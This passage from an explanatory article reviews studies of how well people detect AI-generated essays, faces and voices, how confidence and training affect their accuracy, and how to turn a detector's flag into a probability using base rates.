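| Expert 5 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 7 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 |
| Majority vote | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Over the four later rounds, the experts' hit rates average 85.5% and their false alarm rates about 6%. Most of the drop in the hit rate comes from Expert 3.

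The five experts' majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, which was AI-generated. Voting worked so well partly because the experts relied on different cues, so they seldom made the same mistake. For example, one paid attention to whether quotations sounded natural, and another to how the article flowed.

The panel's record doesn't show how reliable any single expert is. Expert 2 wrongly flagged 12% of the human articles over the five rounds, while the panel flagged none. A panel is also expensive. Five readings of one article cost about $14 at the average price the researchers paid, and they take around half an hour in total at the speed the readers reported.

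All the human articles were professionally edited American English, so the results may not carry over to student essays or social media posts. The original five readers also judged short stories from Reddit, which gives a little evidence about another kind of writing. The published averages imply that the first expert caught 29 of the 30 AI stories. But the human stories contained slang, abbreviations and words in capitals that the researchers hadn't asked GPT-4o to imitate, which made the human and AI stories easier to tell apart.

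### When the models change

Expert 3 caught 100% of the AI articles in the second round and 93% in the third. OpenAI then released a new kind of model, o1, and the researchers used its o1-pro version for the fourth round. Expert 3 caught 5 of the 30 AI articles in that round and none of the 30 in the fifth.

Russell and colleagues trace this to Expert 3's assumption that contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" were signs of a human writer. The model o1-pro used them often. The problem did not show up in the false alarm rate, because Expert 3 flagged none of the human articles in the fourth round as AI-generated.

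Other cues were just as temporary. Expert 1 had noticed that AI articles often used certain names. Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude. o1-pro tended to use the names of real people, which made this cue much less useful, but Expert 1 had others and still caught 29 of the 30 o1-pro articles.

Expert 2 did worst on Claude's articles, catching 80% of them and wrongly flagging 30% of the human ones. This expert looked mainly for words that AI overuses and had never used Claude, which overuses different words. However, three other experts who had also never used Claude each caught at least 29 of its 30 articles. Experience with one model can therefore carry over to another, but it is hard to predict for whom.

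The experts as a group noticed that the task had become harder. Their average confidence fell from 4.48 in the third round to 4.21 in the fourth, and in the last round they gave 15% of their answers the lowest possible rating. The averages don't show whether Expert 3 noticed.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all the models in this study. The study is still good evidence that some people could spot AI articles at the time, and that frequent users were a good group in which to look for such people. It can't show that the same five people, or others like them, can spot text from current models.

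An expert can check for a collapse like Expert 3's with a shorter test of ten texts from the new model mixed with ten human ones. A judge who still catches 93% of AI texts would catch five or fewer of the ten only about once in 3,000 attempts, while one who had fallen to 17% would almost always score that low. Detecting a smaller decline, such as from 93% to 80%, would take many more texts.

### What lie detection teaches about rare talent

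Psychologists have tested people's ability to detect lies for much longer than their ability to detect AI output. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without training or special equipment. On average, people were right 54% of the time. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.2 and a bias towards believing what they heard.

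Lie detection does badly on both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. No sign of lying is foolproof, including the fidgeting and lack of eye contact that many people expect from liars, and people often don't find out that someone has deceived them. Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they have a strong motive to be believed. If a teacher decides whether a student used AI by watching how the student denies it, she is relying on lie detection instead of judging the text, and an innocent student with a lot at stake may look guilty.

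Confidence was almost useless for predicting how well judges detected lies. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, combined 18 samples and found an average correlation of 0.04 between accuracy and confidence, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. More confident judges tended to believe more of what they heard, whether or not it was true.

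Part of the reason is that when nearly everyone scores close to 50%, differences in score are mostly luck. The correlation could be higher in a task where some people are much better than others. The correlation also compares different judges, so one person's surer answers could still be right more often than her less sure ones. But someone choosing between two strangers who both say they can spot a liar would learn almost nothing from how sure each one sounds.

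A few people could still be gifted even if the average is 54%. In 2004 the psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman reported that they had found 29 "wizards" of lie detection, people who scored at least 80% on at least two of three tests on which average scores were close to 50%. In 2007, Bond and Uysal replied that chance could explain the results.

If 1,000 people guess every answer on a 20-question detection test, about 21 of them will get at least 15 right. Those 21 will average 77%, and each could honestly show their score to an employer. If they all took a second test, their average would fall to about 50%, and there is only about a one-in-three chance that any of them would reach 15 again.

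Requiring success on two tests out of three is stricter, but not strict enough if the tests are short and many people take them. If each test has ten two-choice questions, a guesser has about a 0.9% chance of scoring at least 80% on two or more tests, so about 43 of 5,000 guessers would qualify. These figures illustrate the problem and don't reconstruct O'Sullivan and Ekman's testing.

Some evidence suggests that luck doesn't explain every high score. The share of people who met the standard varied between groups, and O'Sullivan and Ekman's approach had identified none among thousands of college students. If luck alone made people wizards, some students should have qualified, provided they had the same chances to do so. Two correctional officers later scored over 80% on a first assessment and 90% on a second. A few people may therefore have unusual skill, but one good score isn't enough to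 identify them.

The case for a second test is even clearer when a group contains a few real experts. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 can judge 90% of items correctly and the other 990 guess. The table shows how many of each we would expect to pass:

| | Real experts | Guessers |
|---|---|---|
| Take a 20-item test | 10 | 990 |
| Get 15 or more right | 9.9 | 20.5 |
| Get 15 or more right again, on new items | 9.8 | 0.4 |

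Someone who passes one test is about twice as likely to be a guesser as an expert, but someone who passes two has about a 96% chance of being an expert. Raising the pass mark on the first test to 18 would also keep out nearly all the guessers, but it would fail about a third of the experts.

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, count superior and reproducible performance among the marks of expertise. Only a second test can show that a detector's performance is reproducible. The second score is also the better one to quote, because regression to the mean will usually make it lower than a high first score.

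This kind of selection can happen without anyone organising it. If thousands of people take an online quiz and only the top scorers post their results, readers will see many impressive scores and few ordinary ones. Someone who shows a single screenshot may be an expert or may be one of the 2% who got lucky.

Whether skill lasts can also depend on the material. In *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), university students judged video clips in two sessions a week apart. Students who did well in one session tended to do well in the other when the clips showed children answering yes-or-no questions about something they might have done wrong. Scores from the two sessions were not significantly correlated when the clips showed adults giving true or invented accounts. A second test therefore needs to use the kind of material the expert claims to judge.

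### From one medium to another

Auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, and Kahneman and Klein suggest that they may be good with figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think most professionals have it. It is a source of overconfidence, because neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily see where the skill ends. Similarly, someone who can recognise an AI-generated face may not be able to recognise a cloned voice.

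Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested the same 172 people on both. The participants, aged 18 to 30, saw 40 faces for just under three seconds each. Half were photographs and half came from Adobe Firefly, an image generator. They also heard 40 voices, once each. Half were recordings of people and half were clones made with a tool from ElevenLabs. After each item, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5:

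| | Faces | Voices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.5% | 54.0% |
| d' | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Average confidence | 3.74 | 3.79 |
| Area under the type 2 curve | 59% | 48% |

People were slightly more confident about voices than about faces, although they were much worse at judging voices. Skill with faces explained only about 2% of the variation in skill with voices, a correlation of about 0.15 that just missed statistical significance. Confidence in the two tasks was strongly correlated, at about 0.8. So a person who feels sure about faces will probably feel just as sure about voices, whether or not she can tell real ones from clones.

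The correlation of 0.15 between voice and face scores counts against a single general talent for spotting AI output, but it leaves room for some overlap between the two skills. With only 40 items of each kind, and voice scores so close to chance, luck must have caused much of the variation. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads (not one that Ivory and colleagues report) suggests that luck accounts for about three quarters of the variation in voice scores and two fifths in face scores. Even if the same ability were behind both, scores this noisy would correlate at only about 0.4. The observed correlation has a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.3, which is below that figure.

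The type 2 area of 48% for voices suggests that people were, if anything, slightly more confident when they were wrong, but their average confidence was slightly higher on right answers (3.83) than on wrong ones (3.74). Since these results conflict, the safest reading is that confidence about voices was a poor guide to accuracy. For faces, both analyses show that people were somewhat more confident when they were right.

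The participants were ordinary young adults, so the study can't show whether a proven expert on faces would do well with voices. We have no good reason to assume that expert would until someone tests them on voices. Ivory and colleagues recommend that courts tie expert testimony to the medium in which the witness has shown skill. The same caution makes sense within a medium, since an expert on news articles may have no experience with poems or teenagers' essays.

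### The evidence an expert should supply

A good reputation among colleagues is weaker evidence of skill in AI detection than of skill in many professions. Klein and other researchers often identify experts by asking their peers, which works for fire captains because other firefighters can see how far the fire spread. People who work with a supposed expert in AI detection usually can't see whether she was right, so they may be judging her by how sure she sounds or how plausible her reasons are. Long experience is weak evidence too, unless she can explain how she found out which of her judgements were wrong.

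A better sign is that she knows what she can't do. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and face consequences for their errors, tend to refuse questions outside their field. Someone who says she has never tested herself on edited text or on voices is showing the same kind of caution. That makes her more credible, but it can't replace a score. She should be able to supply:

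- the kind of material she judged, the models that produced the AI items, and the date of the test
- the number of AI items and human items, with her hits and false alarms as counts
- the name of the person who chose the items and kept the answers
- the number of tests she has taken, including any she did badly on
- the result of a second test on new items, if she or anyone else picked her out because of the first
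- her confidence in each answer, if she wants people to rely on her when she says she is sure.

For example, she might write:

> In November 2026 I judged 200 history essays pitched at a 17-year-old's level. Students had written 100 of them under supervision, and three current chatbots, named below, had written the rest. A colleague chose the essays and kept the answer key. I caught 91 of the AI essays and wrongly flagged 3 of the students' essays. I had scored 36 out of 40 on an earlier test with different essays, and I have taken no other tests. I haven't tested myself on essays that students wrote and a chatbot then edited.

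This is strong evidence for a limited claim. Her true hit rate on such essays is probably between 84% and 95%. Three false alarms among 100 student essays support the claim that she wrongly flags fewer than one in ten, but not fewer than one in twenty. Because she gives the date and names the chatbots, a school that reads her statement a year later can see which newer chatbots her students might be using and ask her to take a short test on those.

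## Whether feedback and training correct misplaced confidence

People seldom find out whether a person or an AI made what they judged, so the obvious way to correct misplaced confidence is to tell them. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, tried this with 254 native Czech speakers, whose average age was 24. Each participant judged 17 pairs of passages about 100 words long. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by a person and the other by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants picked the human passage and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either the right answer after every pair or only their results at the end.

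| | Feedback after each pair | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.1% | 55.4% |
| Average confidence | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Odds of being right, for each extra point of confidence | × 1.09 (p = 0.086) | × 0.87 (p = 0.005) |
| Odds of being right, for each later pair | × 1.05 (p < 0.001) | × 0.99 (p = 0.28) |

Without feedback, people were more often wrong when they felt surer. For someone who would otherwise be right 55% of the time, three extra points of confidence went with a drop in accuracy to about 45%. With feedback, surer answers were slightly more often right, though that link could be due to chance. If feedback made no difference, a gap this large between the two groups' odds ratios would arise less than once in 500 times.

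Feedback quickly improved people's performance, but there is weaker evidence that it taught them the limits of their ability. Their average confidence was about the same as the other group's, and a confidence rating of 4.2 out of 7 can't be compared with an accuracy of 65%. Milička and colleagues say that calibration improved, but their data show better resolution, meaning that people were no longer more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

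The feedback group seems to have improved partly by dropping bad rules. People without feedback expected AI text to be formal and static, and tended to assume that a human had written whichever passage they found easier to read. Their odds of being right were 7.9 times as high when the human passage was the easier one. In the feedback group, the figure was 3.4. Several people without feedback were wrong so consistently that they had probably stuck to a rule that favored the wrong answer, and nobody in the feedback group was wrong that consistently.

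One model wrote all the AI passages, and nobody took a later test without feedback, so the gain might not last or carry over to another model. Feedback doesn't always work. Milička and colleagues mention that in a study of dating and rental profiles, Jakesch and Hancock's team gave some participants immediate feedback and saw no improvement, even though some language features helped predict which profiles were AI-written. *TURING* (2026), another study of AI text, found a learning effect of 0.1–0.2%, too small to matter.

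### Training people to spot fakes

The most impressive training result comes from *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 people rated about 100 faces on six qualities, including symmetry, attractiveness and memorability. The researchers told participants which faces were AI-generated but left them to notice that AI faces tend to be more symmetrical and less memorable. Before and after the training, participants saw three new faces at a time and picked the AI one. Their accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, where guessing would give 33%, and every participant improved. Under the standard bell-curve model, this corresponds to a rise from about 55% to 80% when judging faces one at a time.

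After the training, participants' confidence also came to match their accuracy, which it hadn't done before. A control study ruled out practice at the test as the explanation. MacLaurin reports in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that a Canadian laboratory then got equally large gains with less than an hour of training.

All the AI faces came from one generator, StyleGAN3. Dawel, Mah and colleagues say in *People can learn to spot AI faces* that they don't yet know whether the method works for other generators or how long the benefit lasts.

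Pointing out visual flaws usually achieves less. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a study of 184 people, those who had a short training session did 2.8 percentage points better than those who had none. They caught more AI faces but became worse at recognising real ones. Training can have this effect simply by making people more suspicious. However, *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) tested several short lessons, and none reduced accuracy on real images, either immediately or two weeks later.

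*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* reports a better result for professionals, with thirty minutes of instruction raising the accuracy of 32 US analysts by 9 percentage points, mostly by helping them recognise real photographs. However, that figure seems mainly to reflect one set of images being easier than the other. The two halves of the group saw the sets in opposite orders, and the 9 points are the amount by which one half's gain exceeded the other's. Both halves had the training, so its effect cancels out of that difference.

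The two gains were about 1 and 10 points, averaging about 5.5. The average gain was about 8 points on AI images and 3 on real ones. The study also found that d' rose by 0.36, and this figure isn't affected because it averages the two halves. The analysts therefore improved without becoming worse on real photographs. Some of the improvement could still have come from practice, because the study had no untrained group.

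Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, give the clearest evidence that feedback can leave people overconfident. They showed 110 people 40 videos with sound, half of them deepfakes, and gave the right answer after each one. Participants then judged the same 40 videos again, and later repeated the whole procedure with a second set of 40.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
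| Accuracy, first viewing | 63.3% | 59.5% |
| Accuracy, second viewing | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| Confidence, reported at the end of the set | 77.6% | 76.7% |

Although participants had already been told whether each video was real or fake, they misjudged almost a third on the second viewing, including about a fifth of those they had judged correctly the first time. They caught more deepfakes but still called about a quarter of the real videos fake. The average rates suggest that they became better at telling real from fake (d' rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the first set and from 0.5 to 0.95 in the second) and less biased towards answering "real". Part of the rise in d' must come from remembering particular videos.

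Confidence was 12 or 13 points above accuracy over both viewings, and still 8 to 10 points above on the second viewing alone. By the end, each person had received feedback on 160 answers. The feedback gave the correct label each time, but people may not have kept count of their mistakes. Hashmi and colleagues asked about confidence only once per set, so it may have been higher at the start.

People who have been trained may also feel that they have improved, but that feeling is weaker evidence than a test score. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a study of deepfake faces, 89.9% of participants said the training had made them better at the task. Five months later, most of those who returned were still using unnatural skin and an overly perfect style as cues. Those cues may be sound, but participants' continued use of them is not evidence that they are.

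None of these studies found that feedback lowered confidence without changing accuracy, a result that would be useful for people whose skill can't be improved. But confidence can fall without feedback. People judging product reviews in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) weren't told the correct answers during the task. Their confidence fell steadily and their accuracy rose slightly, though on average they were still much too confident. In the scam-call study by Bhatti and colleagues, 12 of the 22 listeners said their confidence had fallen, yet many of them still rated individual answers as fairly or very certain. People's general modesty about their skill is therefore a weak guide to how sure they will be of a particular answer.

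In a course, feedback seems to matter more than lessons. *Feedback and education improve detection of image manipulation on social media* (2025) found that feedback helped people detect manipulated images and that adding lessons brought no significant further gain. Help from an AI system may teach even less. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged news items and discussed them with an AI system. Participants judged better while they had the help but built no lasting skill.

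### Weather, trivia and handwriting

Attempts to correct misplaced confidence have been studied for longer in forecasting, where the best-known success is weather forecasting. American forecasters have given probabilities of rain since the 1960s, and in 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler published results for 24,859 such forecasts made in Chicago over four years. The forecasters were very well calibrated. When they gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time. According to the review by Lichtenstein and colleagues, Murphy and Winkler credited this to the forecasters' long experience of stating probabilities.

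Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, whatever they predicted. Teachers seldom learn whether a student or an AI wrote an essay, so they can get that kind of feedback only by practising on texts of known origin.

The forecaster's experience also stays useful, because rain in Chicago follows much the same patterns from one decade to the next. A teacher may learn that when she feels 80% sure, she is right 70% of the time, but that correction is based on particular chatbots and may be wrong for later ones.

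People can learn calibration in far less time than a career. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people answer 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions per session and give the probability that each answer was correct. After each session, participants received a detailed report on their calibration. One group did 11 sessions and another did three. Both improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came right after the first report.

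The skill transferred only partly. Participants were somewhat better calibrated on harder or easier questions, on new subjects and on questions with four options. They were no better at giving ranges for unknown quantities or at judging whether handwriting came from a European or an American. The handwriting task is the closest to AI detection because both involve judging where a piece of work came from. Someone who has trained on trivia questions therefore has little reason to trust her confidence about essays. Still, 200 answers and one good report may be enough training if she practices on the kind of material she will be judging.

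### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

Feedback from events doesn't help much if people can explain it away. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on about two decades of predictions by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They gave more than 80,000 probability estimates for outcomes such as the fall of a government. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Experts who were wrong often argued that they had almost been right or would soon be proved right.

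A judge of AI text can make similar excuses. If she flags an essay and the student produces handwritten drafts, she can say that he copied them from a chatbot, and occasionally she will be right. To avoid making excuses, she can decide beforehand what evidence would count against her. She can also get feedback faster than Tetlock's experts, who might wait five years to learn whether a prediction had come true. She can judge 20 prepared texts and check the answers in an hour. We can't infer how overconfident she will be from how overconfident they were about distant political events.

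Tetlock later helped run a forecasting team in a tournament funded by the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, in which volunteers gave probabilities for 199 political and economic events. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. They also put the top 2% of forecasters from the first year into elite teams for the second. Training, teamwork and elite teams each improved both calibration and resolution. According to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and teams in the first year were 23% more accurate than individuals. Both figures refer to differences in Brier scores, not in the percentage of correct answers.

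One part of the training applies directly to judging AI text. It taught people to start with how often similar events happen and only then adjust for the details of the case. Someone checking essays would therefore ask what share of them are likely to be AI-written before reacting to a suspicious phrase. She may not know, because estimates of how many students use chatbots rest largely on what students admit, but even a range such as 10% to 40% is better than ignoring the question.

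The benefits of teamwork may carry over less well from forecasting to AI detection, because everyone judging an essay reads the same words, while a forecaster can bring her colleagues a news report they have missed. A second reader helps only if she notices something different, as Russell and colleagues' five experts did. Each reader should write down her own probability that the text is AI-generated before they discuss it.

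Scoring is the hardest part to assess because everyone in the tournament could see their Brier scores, so comparing groups can't show how much the scores helped. The scores did make excuses harder, because the forecasters had committed to a number and the organisers had written precise rules for settling each question.

### Reasons to be wrong, and a written record

Asking people to justify their answers doesn't reliably improve them. In *TURING*, letting annotators select features of a text to explain their decisions had very little effect on accuracy. Asking people for reasons against their answers is more promising. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people to choose an answer to a general-knowledge question and then write down a reason for or against it. Writing a reason against their answer made people better calibrated, but writing one in favour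 did not, presumably because they had already thought of it.

Someone about to write "AI, 90%" could therefore ask what kind of person might have written the text. A student writing in a second language, or one taught a rigid five-paragraph structure, may write the same bland prose that made her suspicious. Before writing "human, 90%", she could ask what prompt would have produced the text. None of the studies above tested this habit on AI detection. It takes a few seconds, and she could use the log described below to check whether it helps.

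She should also record her answer before learning the truth, because people's memory of their earlier judgments is unreliable. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Someone who learns that a picture is AI-generated may likewise sincerely remember having suspected it, and only a note made at the time can show whether she did.

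### A practice log

A log can be a spreadsheet with one row per text. The judge fills in the first four columns before she sees the answer and doesn't change them afterwards:

| Column | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and text | 7 December, practice text 14, book review |
| Answer and confidence | AI, 80% |
| Main reason | Every paragraph ends with a neat summary |
| Best reason it might be wrong | Reviewers for small magazines often write like this |
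| True origin, and how it is known | Human, printed in 2019 |
| Model, if AI | None |

The judge can practise on 20 new texts a week, which a helper can prepare in the same way as for the afternoon test. Twenty at a time is enough, because Loth and colleagues found that accuracy declined in longer sessions. She should check the correct answer as soon as she has recorded her own, since immediate feedback worked for the Czech readers. She shouldn't reuse texts, because she might remember the answers.

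She should keep everyday judgements on a separate sheet. If she checks only the texts that made her suspicious, the results will overstate her skill, so she should score an everyday judgement only if she would have learned the answer whatever she had said. This would be the case if, for instance, a colleague picked essays at random and asked all their authors for their drafts. The "true origin" column will stay blank for most rows on this sheet.

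She should score her log after every 100 practice texts, or every five weeks at 20 a week, because scoring more often would mostly show noise. Each time, she compares her average confidence with her accuracy, counts hits and false alarms separately, and calculates her Brier score. If she was right 70% of the time when she wrote 90%, she should write something closer to 70% when she next feels that sure, and see whether the gap closes over the next 100 texts. She should also look up the reasons she gave for her most confident mistakes and stop relying on any that recur.

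Someone who judges other people's work should be retested after a major model release if those people are likely to use the new model, even if she doesn't use it herself. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* points out that visual glitches can disappear with a software update. Similarly, Liam Dugan, one of the researchers who built a training game for spotting machine-written text, says in Penn Engineering's *In Question* that people will have to keep training as models' errors change.

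The retest needs about 20 texts from the new model, mixed with 20 human ones and judged without feedback. Suppose she normally catches 80% of AI texts. If her skill is unchanged, she has a 3% chance of catching 12 or fewer of the 20, so a score that low is a good sign that her skill has dropped. If her hit rate has fallen to 50%, she has an 87% chance of scoring that low. With only ten AI texts and a cutoff of five, that chance would be 62%. She should also check how often she mistakes human texts for AI.

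If the alarm goes off, she should stop quoting her old score for work that might come from the new model and start a new count of 100 practice texts that includes some from that model. If it doesn't, she can continue the log, add the new model to her weekly practice, and note the retest date beside her score.

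## How to use a tested judgement in a single case

A teacher who has flagged an essay needs to know the chance that AI wrote it. That chance depends on her hit rate, her false alarm rate, and the share of AI-written essays in the pile it came from.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose AI models wrote 100 of 1,000 essays. One judge has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 40%, similar to the university lecturers' results. Another has a hit rate of 92.7% and a false alarm rate of 4.0%, the average for Russell and colleagues' five experts.

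| | Weaker judge | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged, of 100 | 60 | 93 |
| Human essays flagged, of 900 | 360 | 36 |
| Chance that a flagged essay is AI | 14% | 72% |

The weaker judge gets 60% of essays right, yet six out of seven of her flags are wrong, because there are so many more human essays for her to misjudge. If *H* is the hit rate, *F* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate, the chance that a flagged item is AI is

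*H* × *b* / [*H* × *b* + *F* × (1 − *b*)].

The calculation is easier in odds. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9, and a flag multiplies them:

odds after the flag = odds before × *H*/*F*

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. The expert's flag multiplies the starting odds by about 23, which gives odds of 2.6 and a probability of 2.6/3.6, or 72%. The weaker judge's flag multiplies the starting odds by only 1.5.

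| Base rate | Weaker judge's flag | Expert's flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 55% |
| 10% | 14% | 72% |
| 30% | 39% | 91% |
| 50% | 60% | 96% |

When the judge calls an essay human, the multiplier is (1 − *H*)/(1 − *F*). At a base rate of 10%, a verdict of "human" from the weaker judge lowers the chance that the essay is AI-written only to 7%, while the same verdict from the expert lowers it to about 1%.

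All this assumes that the essay resembles the ones in the test. The result also depends on how accurately the false alarm rate was measured. If the expert's true rate were 8%, the 72% would fall to 56%.

### Converting confidence from a balanced test

Confidence needs the same treatment. A judge who is right 80% of the time when she says "AI, 80%" on a balanced test has odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of the items in her daily work are AI, the base-rate odds are 1 to 19, so her odds become 4/19, or about 17%. The general formula is

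odds in the new setting = odds in the test × (new base-rate odds / test base-rate odds).

| Chance of AI on a balanced test | Where 5% are AI | Where 10% are AI | Where 30% are AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 31% | 63% |
| 90% | 32% | 50% | 79% |
| 95% | 50% | 68% | 89% |
| 99% | 84% | 92% | 98% |

The first column should come from her record, not her stated confidence. Her "human" answers are more likely to be right where AI is rare, so "human, 80%" becomes "human, 99%" where 5% of items are AI.

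If she already lowers her confidence in daily work because she knows AI essays are uncommon there, she should not also apply the formula, since that would count the base rate twice.

### When nobody knows the base rate

A school may know only that AI wrote between 10% and 40% of its essays. An essay the expert flags then has a 72% to 94% chance of being AI-written, and one the weaker judge flags has a 14% to 50% chance. If the school would make the same decision at both ends of a judge's range, it doesn't need a better estimate.

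The calculation can also start from the desired certainty and find the base rate it requires. For an expert's flag to give 95% certainty, AI must have written about 45% of the essays, compared with 93% for the weaker judge's flag. If that base rate seems implausible, the flag alone is not enough to act on.

A skilled judge can estimate the base rate from the share of a large pile that she flags:

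base rate = (share flagged − *F*) / (*H* − *F*)

If the expert flags 13% of the essays, the estimate is about 10%. The method fails for the weaker judge because her estimate would jump from 10% to 30% if she flagged 46% of the essays instead of 42%.

Published figures can be a starting point, but they need careful reading. De Vos (2026), in *The rise of AI suspicion*, mentions an analysis in which one in five randomly chosen Kindle e-books contained more than 25% AI-generated text. A book above that threshold may still be mostly human-written, and the share of such books could be very different among, say, novels from large publishers.

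### Deciding when to act

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *A* be the cost of accusing an innocent person, *M* the cost of missing an AI item and *p* the chance that the item is AI. Accusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and letting the item pass costs *p* × *M*. Accusing is therefore the better choice only when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

Suppose a teacher as skilled as the experts reads 150 essays, 15 of them written by AI. She decides that accusing one innocent student is as bad as missing 19 AI essays, so before accusing a student she needs at least a 19/20, or 95%, chance that AI wrote the essay. She will flag about 14 AI essays and 5 human ones. Each flagged essay has a 72% chance of being AI, which is below her threshold. If she accused all 19 students, the false accusations would do as much harm as missing about 100 AI essays.

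Asking a student for drafts does much less harm. If she considers bothering an honest student half as bad as missing an AI essay, the threshold for asking is one third, and she should ask all 19. Suppose that 90% of honest students can produce convincing drafts, and that 20% of those who used AI can fake them. Students who used AI are then eight times as likely as honest students to fail to produce drafts (80% against 10%). Failing to produce them raises the chance that a student used AI from 72% to just over 95%, while producing them lowers it to 36%.

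The decision depends on these two percentages, which are invented. If 20% of honest students had lost their drafts, the chance would reach only 91%, and the teacher still shouldn't accuse. The weaker judge would flag 63 of the 150 essays, 54 of them by honest students. Only 14% of her flags would be correct, which is too few to justify even asking for drafts.

### What a second reader adds

If a second expert also flags the essay, and the two make their mistakes independently, the odds that AI wrote it rise by another factor of 23, which raises the chance from 72% to 98%. With two weaker judges, the second flag raises the chance only from 14% to 20%.

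Readers who rely on the same cues don't make independent mistakes. Suppose the second expert flags 95% of the AI essays that the first one flagged, but also half of the human essays that the first one wrongly flagged. Her agreement then multiplies the odds that the essay is AI-written by only 1.9, which raises the chance to 83%.

A tester can measure this overlap by giving both readers the same test and counting how many of the first reader's false alarms the second repeats. The test has to be long because good readers make few false alarms. A reader with a 4% false alarm rate would make about 12 on 300 human-written texts. In a real case, the second reader should get the essay mixed in with others, without being told which one is under suspicion.

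### When "AI-generated" means "bad"

Many people online may accuse the same book of being AI-written, but they don't always mean it literally. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of bestselling books. A language model picked out 38 that seemed to make this accusation, but two of them made no such claim. Of the other 36, 19 relied mainly on prose style, shallow content or poor writing, and seven offered no evidence. Another seven pointed to something more concrete, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or AI output visible in the book.

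Some reviewers accused a book of being AI-written as a way of calling it bad. Two made the accusation against books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Another wrote that a guide was "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language".

Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13% of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 4% of those for books about gardening, history or self-help. Books about AI may contain more AI-generated text, but their readers may also be quicker to suspect it.

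Eight books drew two or more accusations, but reviewers also cited concrete evidence about how the book was made for only four of them. Dibia doesn't treat agreement alone as corroboration. One guide to a computer-security exam drew four accusations, all without such evidence. Exam guides follow a published list of topics, so several readers could find a human-written one formulaic and wrongly conclude that AI wrote it.

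The study measured suspicion and didn't establish who wrote the books. Someone weighing many accusations can still use its distinction by setting aside complaints about quality and checking the claims that can be verified.

### The standard for software

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose a stricter way to choose between automated detectors. An institution sets a cap on the false alarm rate, adjusts each detector to stay under it, and compares how much AI text each one misses. Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching texts from each of four AI models. With a cap of 0.5%, only the commercial detector Pangram stayed under the cap without losing its ability to catch AI text.

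The experts' false-alarm rate of 4.0% is eight times the 0.5% cap, and the weaker judge's 40% is 80 times the cap. Both could meet it by flagging only the most suspicious texts. Under the standard bell-curve model, the expert would then still catch about 74% of AI texts, but the weaker judge would catch only 2%. The experts' majority vote produced no false alarms on 150 human articles, but it would take about 600 articles without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.5%.

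Even a detector that meets the 0.5% cap on false positives can't settle every case. Suppose it catches 99% of AI texts. If 10% of the texts it checks are AI-written, a flagged text has a 96% chance of being AI-written, but if only 1% are, the chance falls to 67%. If journalists ran 1,000 human-written prize stories through it, they could expect it to wrongly flag about five.

The test used human passages from before 2020 and AI models from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates may differ on current writing. The absence of an AI flag may also be weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Dibia cites research on literary prose in which leading detectors caught 97% of AI text from ordinary prompts but 3% from a model fine-tuned on an author's books.

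### Evidence that doesn't depend on style

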